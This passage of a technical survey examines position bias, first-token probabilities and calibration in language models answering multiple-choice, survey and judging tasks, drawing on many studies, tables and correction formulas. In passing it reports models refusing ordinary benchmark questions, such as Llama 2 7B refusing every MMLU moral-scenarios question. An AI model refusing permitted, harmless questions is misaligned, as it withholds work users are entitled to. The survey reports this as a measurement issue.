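Llama did better in every language when the passage came first. Menschikov and colleagues conclude that Qwen favours late passages, but most of its differences are small enough to be chance. The contrast between the models still supports their broader conclusion that position bias depends more on the model than on the language. Language does affect the size of the bias, since Llama lost 2 points in English and 8.5 in Hindi when the passage wasn't first.

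They measured uncertainty over all $n$ tokens of an answer, using the probability $p_i$ that the model gave to each token it wrote:

$$\text{uncertainty} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

The paper reports that entropy, its measure of uncertainty, often rises when the relevant passage is in the model's favoured position, but the results are mixed. A consistent rise would be a serious problem for any confidence score, because the model would look less sure where it is most accurate. With the plain prompt, Llama's entropy was lowest with the relevant passage first in all five languages, which is also where its accuracy was highest. The opposite pattern appeared in German and Hindi, but only when the prompt attached a relevance score to each passage. It was strongest when every score was zero, and the prompt told the model to say it had no answer if the scores were too low.

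The uncertainty values, like the first-token probabilities, differ between the two families. With the plain prompt, both models were right about 77% to 78% of the time, averaged across languages and positions, but Llama's average uncertainty was 0.23 and Qwen's was 0.11.

Comparing uncertainty across languages within one model is also unreliable. Qwen's uncertainty was lowest in Hindi, the language in which it was least accurate. This may be because its tokenizer splits Hindi words into many small tokens. Once a word has begun, the remaining tokens are easy to predict, which lowers the average uncertainty. Qwen took about seven times as long to run on the Hindi questions as on the English ones, which fits this explanation. A score based on a single option letter avoids this problem because the letter is one token regardless of the question's language.

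## Does the first token show what the model answers when it writes or reasons?

Chat models often begin a reply with something other than an option letter. One might write "Sure! The answer is (C)", and another might decline to give an opinion. As in the example about moons, the letter with the highest first-token probability can then differ from the answer the model writes.

### Replies that disagree with their first token

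Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. They recorded the top-ranked letter at the first token, let the model finish its reply, and used a trained classifier to identify the option given in the reply. They then measured the mismatch rate, which is the share of questions on which the two differ.

On 414 survey questions about public issues, the mismatch rate between the first token and the written reply fell with size among the Llama 2 models, from 66.2% for 7B to 13.3% for 70B. Some mismatches were refusals, and the 7B model refused about half the questions, but many came from replies that did choose an option. On MMLU, the rate ranged from 9.0% for Mixtral 8x7B to 51.4% for Llama 2 7B, even though the prompt asked for a single letter.

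Stricter wording helped most of the models a little, but an example answer in the prompt often made things worse. When the example ended in "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B's top-ranked letter was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt told it to start with a letter and gave no example. Its written answers were spread much more evenly across the letters, so the first token mostly reflected the example.

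*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same year, tested whether written answers are also more stable when the options are reordered. The table gives its MMLU results. The last two columns show the entropy, in bits, of a model's answers over several shuffles of the options. An entropy of 0 means the model chose the same text every time.

| Model | Mismatch rate | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written answer | Order entropy, first token | Order entropy, written answer |
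|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

Mistral usually started with a letter, and its first-token and written answers were equally stable. For the other three models, the written answers were clearly more stable. So some of the order sensitivity researchers found in older chat models came from reading tokens the models weren't going to write. But the written answers still changed, and reordering the options changed them more than typos or swapped words did.

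Part of the problem was reading the wrong token. Gemma usually began its reply with "Answer:", so its letter was the third token, and the Llama 2 models began with a space. Reading the later token made the answers slightly more stable, but still less stable than the written answers.

Comparing accuracies is a poor way to detect mismatches. Mistral's first-token and written answers disagreed on a tenth of the questions, but their accuracies differed by only 0.4 points because the disagreements helped and hurt accuracy about equally. Written answers also aren't always a fairer test of knowledge than first tokens. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios section, so its written score there was zero.

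In the survey results, written answers were more consistent across option orders than first-token answers for five of the six models. Some of that consistency may come from refusals, because a model that refuses in every order counts as perfectly consistent.

### Making the letter come first

Prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's reply, is the most direct fix. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, by Cappelletti and colleagues, prefilled the reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and compared this with adding an instruction to reply only with one of the options. The first two columns below give the share of MMLU questions on which the most probable token in the whole vocabulary was an option letter. The accuracies come from comparing only the probabilities of the option letters.

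| Model | Letter on top, no prefill | Letter on top, prefilled | Accuracy, no prefill | Accuracy, added instruction | Accuracy, prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 63.1% | 63.7% | 68.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 68.9% | 68.3% | 69.1% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 65.1% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 76.4% | 78.8% | 79.7% |

Llama 3.1 8B would have started its response with an answer letter on fewer than one in ten questions, yet its most probable letter was correct 63.1% of the time. Letter probabilities can therefore carry a lot of information about what a model knows, even when it is unlikely to write a letter. They are less trustworthy as confidence scores, and prefilling lowered the calibration error of all four models on MMLU.

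The added instruction was less reliable than prefilling. It lowered Mistral Nemo's accuracy by seven points, but it raised Gemma 2 9B's from 33.9% to 70.2%, close to the 72.1% reached with prefilling.

Prefilling doesn't guarantee a letter, as the results for Phi-4 show. It also changes the behavior it is meant to measure, because a model that would have refused or hedged is pushed to choose an option. Cappelletti and colleagues found that prefilled answers were about as accurate as freely written ones, but two methods with the same accuracy can choose different options on many questions. Reading the written reply avoids this problem but requires generating the whole reply and finding the chosen option in it.

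### Does the mismatch persist in newer models?

When a prompt contains two instructions, the most likely first token can differ from the model's eventual answer on nearly every item. In the main experiment of *Scoring the Wrong Question* (September 2026), the prompt quoted a multiple-choice question that ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. It then asked how many of 100 readers would get the question right, allowing only 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 as answers. For three Qwen3 models, the most likely first token was an option letter on 95% to 98% of the items, because the models answered the quoted question before making the forecast.

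Together, the five permitted numbers received almost no probability, with a median of about one in a hundred million for the 14B model and far less for the two smaller models. The forecast produced by rescaling these probabilities had an average AUC of 0.49 for predicting whether a reader model would answer correctly, which is no better than chance. Prefilling the answer with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the AUC to 0.62.

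Ordinary prompts seem to cause less trouble than they did in 2024. *MORABLES* (2025), a test about the morals of fables, found that the option labels were consistently among GPT-4o's 20 most probable first tokens. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) asked several open-weight models, including the Qwen3.5 family, to reply with a letter. Four of the models sometimes wrote out the option's text instead, but software that allowed for this failed to match only 0.1% to 3.2% of their replies to an option.

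None of these figures is a mismatch rate in the 2024 sense, because a model that starts with "The" may still choose its top-ranked letter, and an opening "A" may be the English word rather than an option. Anyone using first-token probabilities with a new model can measure the mismatch rate by letting the model finish a few hundred replies and comparing the answer in each with the top-ranked letter.

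### What a letter's probability means after reasoning

If a model reasons before it answers, the first token of its reply only begins the reasoning. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely first token an average probability of 0.995 on school mathematics problems. Forcing it to start with one of the other top 20 tokens hardly changed its accuracy.

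The obvious alternative is to wait for the final letter and read its probability there. But by then the model has the whole chain of reasoning in front of it, and the chain usually names the answer. The probability mostly measures how well the letter fits that text. For a question $x$, the overall probability of an answer $y$ is an average over all the chains $r$ that the model might write:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, r)$$

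Suppose that 60% of a model's chains conclude that Australia's capital is Canberra and 40% conclude that it is Sydney, and that after each chain the model gives 0.99 probability to the letter matching that conclusion. The overall probability of Canberra is then 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60, but any single run shows 0.99 for one of the two cities. The answer's entropy is 0.67 nats across chains and only 0.06 nats once a chain is complete. Nearly all the uncertainty therefore comes from which chain the model writes, and greedy decoding hides it by producing the same chain every time.

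Real models often seem to choose an answer abruptly. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracked confidence in the final answer through chains of reasoning about mathematics problems. Confidence clustered near 0 and 1, and in most chains a single sentence caused the switch. Gemma 4 26B often settled on its answer after 13% to 23% of the chain, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%, so a probability read at the end comes long after that point.

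*Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning in seven models on MMLU. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen letter in all seven, and raised it more for wrong answers than for right ones. Some of that difference is probably because right answers already had high probabilities, which left less room for an increase.

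Their comparison of calibration is more convincing. On questions where a model chose the same option with and without reasoning, so that accuracy was identical, reasoning increased every model's expected calibration error. The error rose from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o. Across all questions, GPT-4o's error fell slightly because its reasoning also corrected some mistakes.

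The letter doesn't always agree with the text before it. In one of their examples, a model was asked which option is not a symptom of a severe allergic reaction. It wrote that a slow heartbeat is a symptom, then chose it anyway. The choice was right, and its probability was about ten percentage points higher than without the reasoning. In another example, a coherent but wrong chain of reasoning ended in a letter with a probability of 0.94, compared with more than 0.99 after typical correct reasoning. So the final probability can retain some information, though in a narrow range near 1.

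### Hiding the answer from the model

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested the explanation on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. After Qwen3-VL-8B had reasoned and answered, they replaced every mention of its final answer in the reasoning chain with a mask and recalculated the probability of that answer.

The prediction rejection ratio measures how well a signal picks out wrong answers for rejection, with 1 for a perfect signal and 0 for random rejection. On 3,900 questions where the chain of reasoning had named the answer, the answer's probability scored 0.141 with the chain intact. Masking the mentions of the answer raised the score to 0.475, close to the 0.498 obtained without any reasoning, while masking the same number of random words raised it only to 0.210.

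This is good causal evidence that repeating the answer in the chain makes the answer's probability a less reliable signal of uncertainty. These questions had short written answers rather than option letters, but a letter should be at least as easy to predict from a chain that has already named it. Longer chains tended to go with lower confidence, so chain length doesn't explain the effect.

### Counting answers over repeated samples

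If a model's uncertainty lies in which chain of reasoning it writes, sampling several chains should reveal it. Welch and colleagues sampled ten replies per question and measured the share that agreed with the most common answer. The table gives the rejection ratios for Qwen3-VL-8B answering directly, the same model prompted to reason, and a version trained to reason.

| Test | Answer probability: direct | Reasoning | Thinking | Agreement of ten samples: direct | Reasoning | Thinking |
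|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.357 | 0.107 | 0.434 | 0.455 |
| MathVista | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |
| OK-VQA | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.110 | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.502 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.120 | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |

The answer's probability was a better signal than agreement between samples on all four tests without reasoning, but agreement was better on all four with reasoning or thinking. On MathVista, a test of visual mathematics, the thinking model's answer probability was almost useless, while agreement between its samples worked better than any other score in the table.

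Agreement is only a partial remedy. It got worse with reasoning on the pet photographs, where the model had to name a breed and reasoning didn't improve accuracy either. A model that reaches the same wrong conclusion in every chain will also show perfect agreement. Measuring agreement requires generating ten full chains per question, and the estimate is still rough, with a standard error of about 0.15 in the Canberra example.

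### Asking for confidence in words

A model can also state its confidence after reasoning, which takes a few extra tokens and works through any API. An early study, *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Pawitan and Holmes, 2024), found that GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and a Mistral model had a strong tendency to overstate their confidence.

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six thinking models with similar models that don't reason at length. Across six datasets, the thinking models' stated confidence was better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons, and their calibration improved as the chain of thought went on. The researchers traced the gain to habits such as trying other approaches and backtracking. Ordinary models also improved when worked examples led them to do the same.

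Reasoning can therefore make a model's stated confidence more reliable while making the letter's probability less reliable. This may be because the stated number can reflect false starts and rejected alternatives in the chain, while the letter only has to follow from its conclusion. But a reasoning model's stated confidence can be better calibrated than an ordinary model's and still be poorly calibrated. GPT-6 Sol, for example, made many mistakes when it stated a confidence of 0.9 or more.

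In a related method, Welch and colleagues asked the model whether its answer was correct and read the probability of "yes". On MathVista, the method's rejection ratio rose from 0.473 to 0.557 when the model reasoned, but was only 0.291 for the thinking version. Sampling was more dependable there.

### Does reasoning remove position bias?

Reasoning made little difference to position bias in a 2023 experiment. When Zheng and colleagues told gpt-3.5-turbo to think step by step, RStd fell from 5.5 to 4.5 points on MMLU and rose from 3.3 to 3.4 on the ARC science questions. Accuracy barely changed on either test, so the reasoning may not have settled many of the questions the model was unsure about.

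Li and colleagues found a larger effect in October 2026. The table gives their accuracy ranges on English MMLU questions, in percentage points, with the models' thinking modes turned off.

| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning with five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
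| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Asking for reasoning without giving examples narrowed the range for six of the eight models and cut the average range from 8.0 points to 3.5. GPT-5.2's range stayed at 3.6 points, and DeepSeek-V3.2's widened. When the prompt also contained five reasoned examples, GPT-5.2's range was 8.1 points, compared with 2.2 when it answered directly after five examples. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe bias with reasoned examples as consistently low.

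Under the preference-times-belief model, reasoning might help by making one letter much more probable than the others. If a letter has a probability of 0.99 after reasoning, its log-odds against a single rival are 4.6, so a letter preference of 0.8 can't change the final letter, though it could change a close call. A preference for certain positions could still influence which option the reasoning supports, and the language model would then choose that option with high confidence.

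Li and colleagues call thinking models "nearly immune" to position bias, but they tested thinking mode on only two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4. Thinking clearly reduced the bias only in V3.2. V4 already showed little position bias without thinking, so it had little room to improve, and its accuracy fell when thinking was on. The accuracy range is also a weak test of immunity, because opposite changes cancel out and very accurate models have few answers left to change.

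Results from another model family provide some support. GPT-6.1 Sol always reasons before it answers, and in repeated calls by Ok and colleagues, it changed no more answers when the options were reordered than when their order stayed the same.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues found the opposite when they swapped two of the three options in questions about social stereotypes. Qwen3.5-9B changed 40% to 67% of its answers with thinking on and 18% to 27% with it off. However, at least half of its thinking replies reached the limit of 4,096 tokens, so many chains of thought were probably cut off, and the researchers didn't repeat the thinking runs to check for random variation. The results are therefore more a warning about short token limits than evidence that thinking causes bias.

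In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters made economic choices with and without reasoning. With reasoning, the estimated position bias grew in three of them (from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B, for example) and changed direction in Qwen3 8B, from 0.31 to −1.14. Reasoning also generally made choices more deterministic, which could inflate the estimates but can't explain the change of direction.

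The kind of question may account for much of this disagreement. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that thinking models acting as judges favoured the last option, and that this bias was much weaker on factual questions than on questions of human preference. DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a thinking model, had a similar bias, so thinking probably didn't create it. A model can use reasoning to check a fact and reach the same answer whatever the order of the options, but it has much less to check when the question is about preference.

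## What do the signals mean when a question has no correct answer?

Researchers also ask language models to answer opinion surveys and value questionnaires, and to judge which of two texts is better. Most of these questions have no answer key, so nobody can calculate accuracy, calibration or an AUC. A probability of 0.6 on "very important" could mean a mild preference, or it could be a prediction that about 60% of people would answer that way, since a model trained on many people's writing has learned something about how their opinions vary.

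A flip has at least three possible explanations. The model may be indifferent, so that any slight influence decides the answer. Its preference may be unstable and change with the wording or context. Or it may have a weak but real preference that position bias overrides.

### Separating indifference from an overridden preference

Suppose a researcher asks a model to choose between a concert and a museum, 100 times in each order, and then does the same with a reworded question. These invented results show how often the model chooses the concert:

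| Explanation | Concert first | Concert second | Reworded, concert first | Reworded, concert second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent, no position bias | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Indifferent, favours first place | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Prefers the concert, but position overrides it | 90% | 40% | 90% | 40% |
| Unstable preference | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |

With a single answer per order, the second and third models would most likely both flip and look the same, but repeating the question separates them. Under the preference-times-belief model, with liking for an option in place of belief, an indifferent model's shares for the concert in the two orders add up to 100%, because being listed first helps each option equally. The third model's shares add up to 130%, so it leans towards the concert, and without the position bias it would choose the concert about 71% of the time. The sum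 has a standard error of about 6 points with 100 calls per order, but about 18 with ten, which is too large to reliably distinguish 130% from 100%.

This test fails for a model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt. If it picks the first option every time, the shares are 100% and 0%, whether or not it has a weak preference. The researcher could then make one option gradually more attractive. Say the concert wins from second place once it comes with $5, but the museum needs $15. If first place is worth $b$ dollars and the concert is worth $m$ dollars more than the museum, then

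$$b - m = 5, \qquad b + m = 15$$

so $b = 10$ and $m = 5$. Equal amounts would have indicated indifference. Some evidence for this way of thinking comes from *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, which found that position affected choices mostly where the two options had similar estimated value to the model.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) made open-weight models choose between every pair of items in sets that included jokes and moral dilemmas, while controlling for order, wording and labels. It concludes that several underlying rankings predict the choices better than a single ranking does. If so, a model can change its answer because it switched between two definite preferences, rather than because it has none.

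### Census questions and the letter A

Early survey studies often read a model's opinions directly from its option probabilities. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested this method on 43 models with 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. They reordered the options, kept the letters in alphabetical order, and measured

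$$\text{A-bias} = P(A) - \frac{1}{K}$$

where $P(A)$ is the average option probability of A over the orderings. A model that responds only to content scores zero. All the models had a substantial A-bias, and it was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. Instruction-tuned models were about as biased as base models. The preference for A remained when the researchers also moved the letter A around the list, so it wasn't only a preference for first place.

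How evenly people's answers split varies a lot between these questions. People split almost evenly on sex, but most say no when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. The spread of a base model's answers hardly changed from one question to another. After averaging over option orderings, every base model was close to an even split on every question. Larger models seemed to give more varied answers only before this averaging.

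Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more from question to question. GPT-4's answers came closest to the census, but they were closer to it than to an even split on only six of the 25 questions.

An even split after averaging over option orders can come from an undecided model or from one that always puts all its probability on whichever option is labeled A. The entropy within each ordering distinguishes the two, since it is at its maximum for the undecided model and zero for the one that always answers A.

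The even averages also undermine claims about whose opinions a model shares. Earlier work found that base models best matched lower-income and politically moderate Americans. Dominguez-Olmedo and his co-authors found that these groups' answers were simply the closest to an even split.

### Do models respond to order as people do?

In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared nine models' answers with known patterns in human survey answers. They took opinion questions from the Pew Research Center, reversed the options in 271 of them, and collected 50 answers to each version. Other question pairs tested four more biases, such as the tendency to agree with a statement. No model matched the human pattern on all five biases. Every model also changed its answers in response to typos or scrambled letters, which don't affect people's answers.

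People are harder to sway when they are confident of their opinions. Tjuatja and colleagues looked for the same pattern in nine models. They compared uncertainty, measured as the entropy of a model's answers to the original question, with how much the answers changed when the question was altered. They found no link in seven of the models and only a weak one in the other two.

This seems to conflict with the strong link between small top-two gaps and flips on knowledge questions. Letter bias may be one reason, because it can make an indifferent model look confident. If a model gives whichever of two options comes first a probability of 0.95, the entropy is only 29% of its maximum, yet reversing the options moves each one's probability by 90 percentage points. An indifferent model with no bias has maximum entropy, and its probabilities stay the same when the options are reversed. Letter bias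 probably has more influence on opinion questions, where the content may give the model little reason to choose either option.

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites survey research in which people favoured early options when they read a list and late ones when they heard it. A common explanation is that readers think hardest about the first few options, while listeners remember the last ones best. Neither reason applies directly to a language model, which has the whole list in its input, so we can't use the human results to predict which end a model will favour. The survey researchers' remedy of varying the order between respondents does apply to models.

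### A value benchmark with a fixed order

GYROval, released in September 2026, contains 224 scenarios with two defensible courses of action. In each, one option represents secular values or personal freedom, and a model's score is the share of its answers that choose that option. Didenko and colleagues make a good case for presenting the options in both orders. Models differ in which position they favor, so a fixed order shifts each model's score by an unknown amount. Using both orders only doubles the number of queries and works through APIs that return no probabilities.

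Splitting calls between both option orders also seems to work better than repeating one order. In one experiment, GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human verdicts 60.9% of the time when every call used the same order and 62.5% when the same number of calls covered both orders. For ChatGPT, agreement rose from 55.6% to 58.7%.

They recommend three measures that need no answer key: how often the model picks each position, how often its choice changes when the options are swapped, and position consistency. With two options, the last two give the same information.

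However, the benchmark's main run on 20 models kept the options in one fixed order. A pilot had found no substantial order effect, but the records don't include its sample size or the models it tested. Of the 141 scenarios that an automatic check could classify, 129 had the secular or freedom-oriented option in second place. A model that always picked the second option would score 91.5% on these and appear to hold strong values.

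Content mattered too. Perplexity's Sonar Pro chose the second option 35% of the time when it acted on a user's behalf and 68% of the time when it judged someone else's behaviour. A fixed preference for the second option can't explain that difference, but nobody knows how much such a preference added to each percentage.

Didenko and colleagues mainly found that the ranking of models stayed fairly stable across roles, topics, languages and temperatures. This doesn't rule out a preference for the option listed second, which could also persist across all of these. Most models answered each scenario 30 times at temperature zero and nearly always gave the same answer. Swapping the options in half of those calls would have been far more informative, and the researchers plan to run some of the models in both orders.

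*CCD-Bench* (2025) balanced the order of its options, so each appeared equally often in every position. Each question has ten options, which reflect the values of ten different groups of cultures. Across 17 models, position had a negligible effect on which group's option the models chose. The Nordic option was among the most popular, and its share varied least with position, as one would expect if position bias affects strong preferences less. However, these figures pool all the models, so opposite biases in different models could have cancelled out.

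### Position bias in judges

Language models that act as judges are usually given two answers to a request and choose the better one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that most of its judges favoured the first answer. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) studied this bias at a much larger scale, with 15 judges, 22 tasks and more than 150,000 verdicts. They presented each pair of answers in both orders and repeated a sample of the prompts three times without changing the order.

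The table gives results for five of the judges on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended requests, and DevBench, a set of software tasks. Repeat stability is the average share of repeated verdicts that match the most common one. The lean runs from −1, for a judge that always picks the first answer, to 1, for one that always picks the second.

| Judge | Repeat stability, MT-Bench | Position consistency, MT-Bench | Lean, MT-Bench | Position consistency, DevBench | Lean, DevBench |
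|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

GPT-4o almost never changed its verdict when a prompt was repeated, but it changed its verdict on about a quarter of MT-Bench pairs when the two answers swapped places. Random variation between runs therefore explains very little of its order sensitivity. Position bias also depends on the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was balanced on MT-Bench but favoured the second answer on DevBench.

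Shi and colleagues found that position consistency rose with the quality gap between the two answers, which fits the idea that position decides close calls. But they calculated the gap from the judges' own verdicts. For $n$ pairs, let $W$ and $L$ be the numbers that one model wins and loses in both orders. They counted each changed verdict as a tie, which gives

$$\text{gap} = \frac{|W - L|}{2n} \;\le\; \frac{\text{position consistency}}{2}$$

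A gap of 0.4 therefore requires consistency of at least 80%, and a judge with 20% consistency can't produce a gap above 0.1. The relationship between consistency and the gap is partly arithmetic, so independent human ratings of quality would test it better.

Harder comparisons provide some of that independent evidence. *Reliability without Validity* reports a median flip rate across 16 judges of 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set whose pairs have a correct answer. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench, perhaps because they could work out which answer was right.

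*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) also used JudgeBench. The original verdicts of its four judges were right on 60–69% of the pairs where swapping the answers didn't change the winner, and on 47–51% of the others. The latter range is close to 50% almost by definition, because when two verdicts pick different winners, exactly one is right, so accuracy over both orders has to be 50%. The 60–69% range is more informative, and it means at least three in ten stable verdicts were wrong.

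### Judges in 2026

The newest judges are much less sensitive to order than older ones. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) swapped the answers in 439 pairs and measured the share of verdicts that changed, then subtracted the share that changed when they repeated the prompt without swapping. After this subtraction, the swap changed at most 6% of verdicts for five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared with 37% and 21% for two OpenAI judges from 2024.

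All eight decision models tested had a position bias, with an excess of 8 in 100 for Jev and 24 in 100 for Tev1, despite an instruction in the prompt to ignore the order. The ordinary judges wrote a short explanation before each verdict, which the decision models can't do. That might explain the difference between the two groups, but the study wasn't designed to find the cause.

Because decision models return probabilities, Lukassen and colleagues could check whether verdicts with lower probabilities changed more often. Across most of their bias tests, irrelevant changes to the prompt reversed 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 and 3% of those above 0.9. On about a fifth of the pairs, a typical decision model kept its verdict after a swap but its probability moved by more than 0.10, which matters to anyone who uses the probability as a score.

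Other recent judges do worse. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. Position bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had only a small position bias on MT-Bench in *Reliability without Validity*, but *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on summaries and found 908 pairs where order affected its verdict. It picked whichever summary came second in 794 of those pairs and whichever came first in one.

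Order can also change verdicts even when a model favours neither position overall. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had models decide legal disputes, then reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. Eight models significantly favoured one position, but the reversal changed more outcomes than such a bias could explain. To rule out chance, the study compared these changes with how consistent the models were without any arguments. Repeating the full prompt unchanged would have been a fairer control, because seeing arguments on both sides could make a model less consistent regardless of their order.

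### A tie that nobody judged

Many evaluations judge each pair in both orders and average the results. Suppose a judge compares answers X and Y, and a win for X counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If the judge picks whichever answer comes first, X scores 1 in one order and 0 in the other. The average is 0.5, exactly what X would get from a judge that weighed both answers and called them equal. The same thing can happen over a whole test of 100 pairs:

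| Judge | X wins in both orders | Y wins in both orders | Tie in both orders | Winner changes with order | X's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 20 | 20 | 60 | 0 | 50% |
| Second judge | 20 | 20 | 0 | 60 | 50% |

The first judge found 60 pairs equally good. The second gave no opinion on those pairs that survived a swap, and the average hides this. More generally, if position decides a share $s$ of the pairs and X wins a share $c$ of the rest, its average score is

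$$(1-s)\,c + \frac{s}{2}$$

so position bias pulls every score towards 50%.

Position bias can create false findings. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed experiments in which models chose between texts by people and texts by models. Position decided between 8% and 84% of the items, depending on the run. Llama 3.1 70B picked its own product descriptions over human ones 63% of the time, 19.5 points less often than it picked other models' descriptions, which looked like a bias against its own writing. But position had decided 72% of the comparisons involving its own descriptions and only 26% of those involving other models' descriptions. Among comparisons with the same winner in both orders, it picked its own descriptions 1.9 points more often than other models'.

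*What Proves You Wrong* (2026) avoids the problem by listing order-sensitive pairs separately. It describes them as comparisons the judge can't resolve, but the judge may have a weak preference in some of them. A judge that picks X with probability 0.90 when X comes first and 0.40 when it comes second will usually give two contradictory verdicts. Averaging those verdicts gives a tie, while averaging the probabilities gives 0.65 in favour of X.

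## What does correcting for position bias recover?

If an option probability combines a model's belief about an answer with its preference for a letter, it should be possible to remove the preference and keep the belief. The table describes five methods that try to do this by adjusting the model's answers without changing the model. None needs an answer key. The table also gives the average number of model calls each method makes for a four-option question.

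| Method | Procedure | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic averaging | Ask in all four rotations and average each text's probability | 4 |
| Majority vote | Ask in several orderings and take the text chosen most often | 1 per ordering |
| Reversal product | Ask in one ordering and its reversal, then take the text whose two probabilities have the largest product | 2 |
| PriDe | Estimate the letter preference from rotations of about 5% of the questions, then divide it out of the rest | 1.15 |
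| Batch calibration | Average each letter's probability over many questions, then divide by that average | 1 |

Majority vote is the only one that works when an API returns no probabilities.

### Averaging over the rotations

Rotations spread a fixed letter preference equally over the texts, but there are two ways to average the results. Zheng and colleagues averaged the probabilities themselves. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyJev Technical Report*, averaged their logarithms and then applied softmax. Under the preference-times-belief model, only the logarithms recover the belief exactly:

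$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\ln q_t(o) = \ln c(o) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\ell}\ln w(\ell) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\ln Z_t$$

As before, $c$ is the belief and $w$ is the letter preference. $q_t(o)$ is the option probability of text $o$ in rotation $t$, and $Z_t$ is the normalizing constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The last two terms are the same for every text, so softmax removes them.

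The choice of average can greatly change the estimated confidence. In an earlier example, Canberra had a probability of 0.99 at A and 0.27 at B, and the model's belief without the letter preference was 0.88. Averaging the logarithms recovers the 0.88, while averaging the probabilities gives 0.63. Both averages choose Canberra, as they always agree on the answer when there are two options. This gap in confidence may partly explain why Zheng and colleagues found that cyclic averaging made the probabilities much more even.

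Real models don't follow the formula exactly. Zhang and colleagues tested eleven models on two tasks with 20 options each, sorting bank customers' requests and sorting newsgroup posts. Reversing the list changed about 33% of the answers on each task. After they averaged the logarithms over all 20 rotations, reversing the list still changed 14% and 18% of the answers, although the formula predicts no changes. The averaging also raised accuracy by 7.2 and 5.9 points, and every model improved on both tasks.

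Averaging over every rotation can take 20 calls per question. Stopping once the leading option is far enough ahead can reduce that number. The target was 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of answers would differ from the full average. Qwen2.5-7B met it using an average of 10.6 of 18 rotations on one task and 9.0 of 20 on another, but Qwen3-8B missed it on both tasks.

### Votes and products

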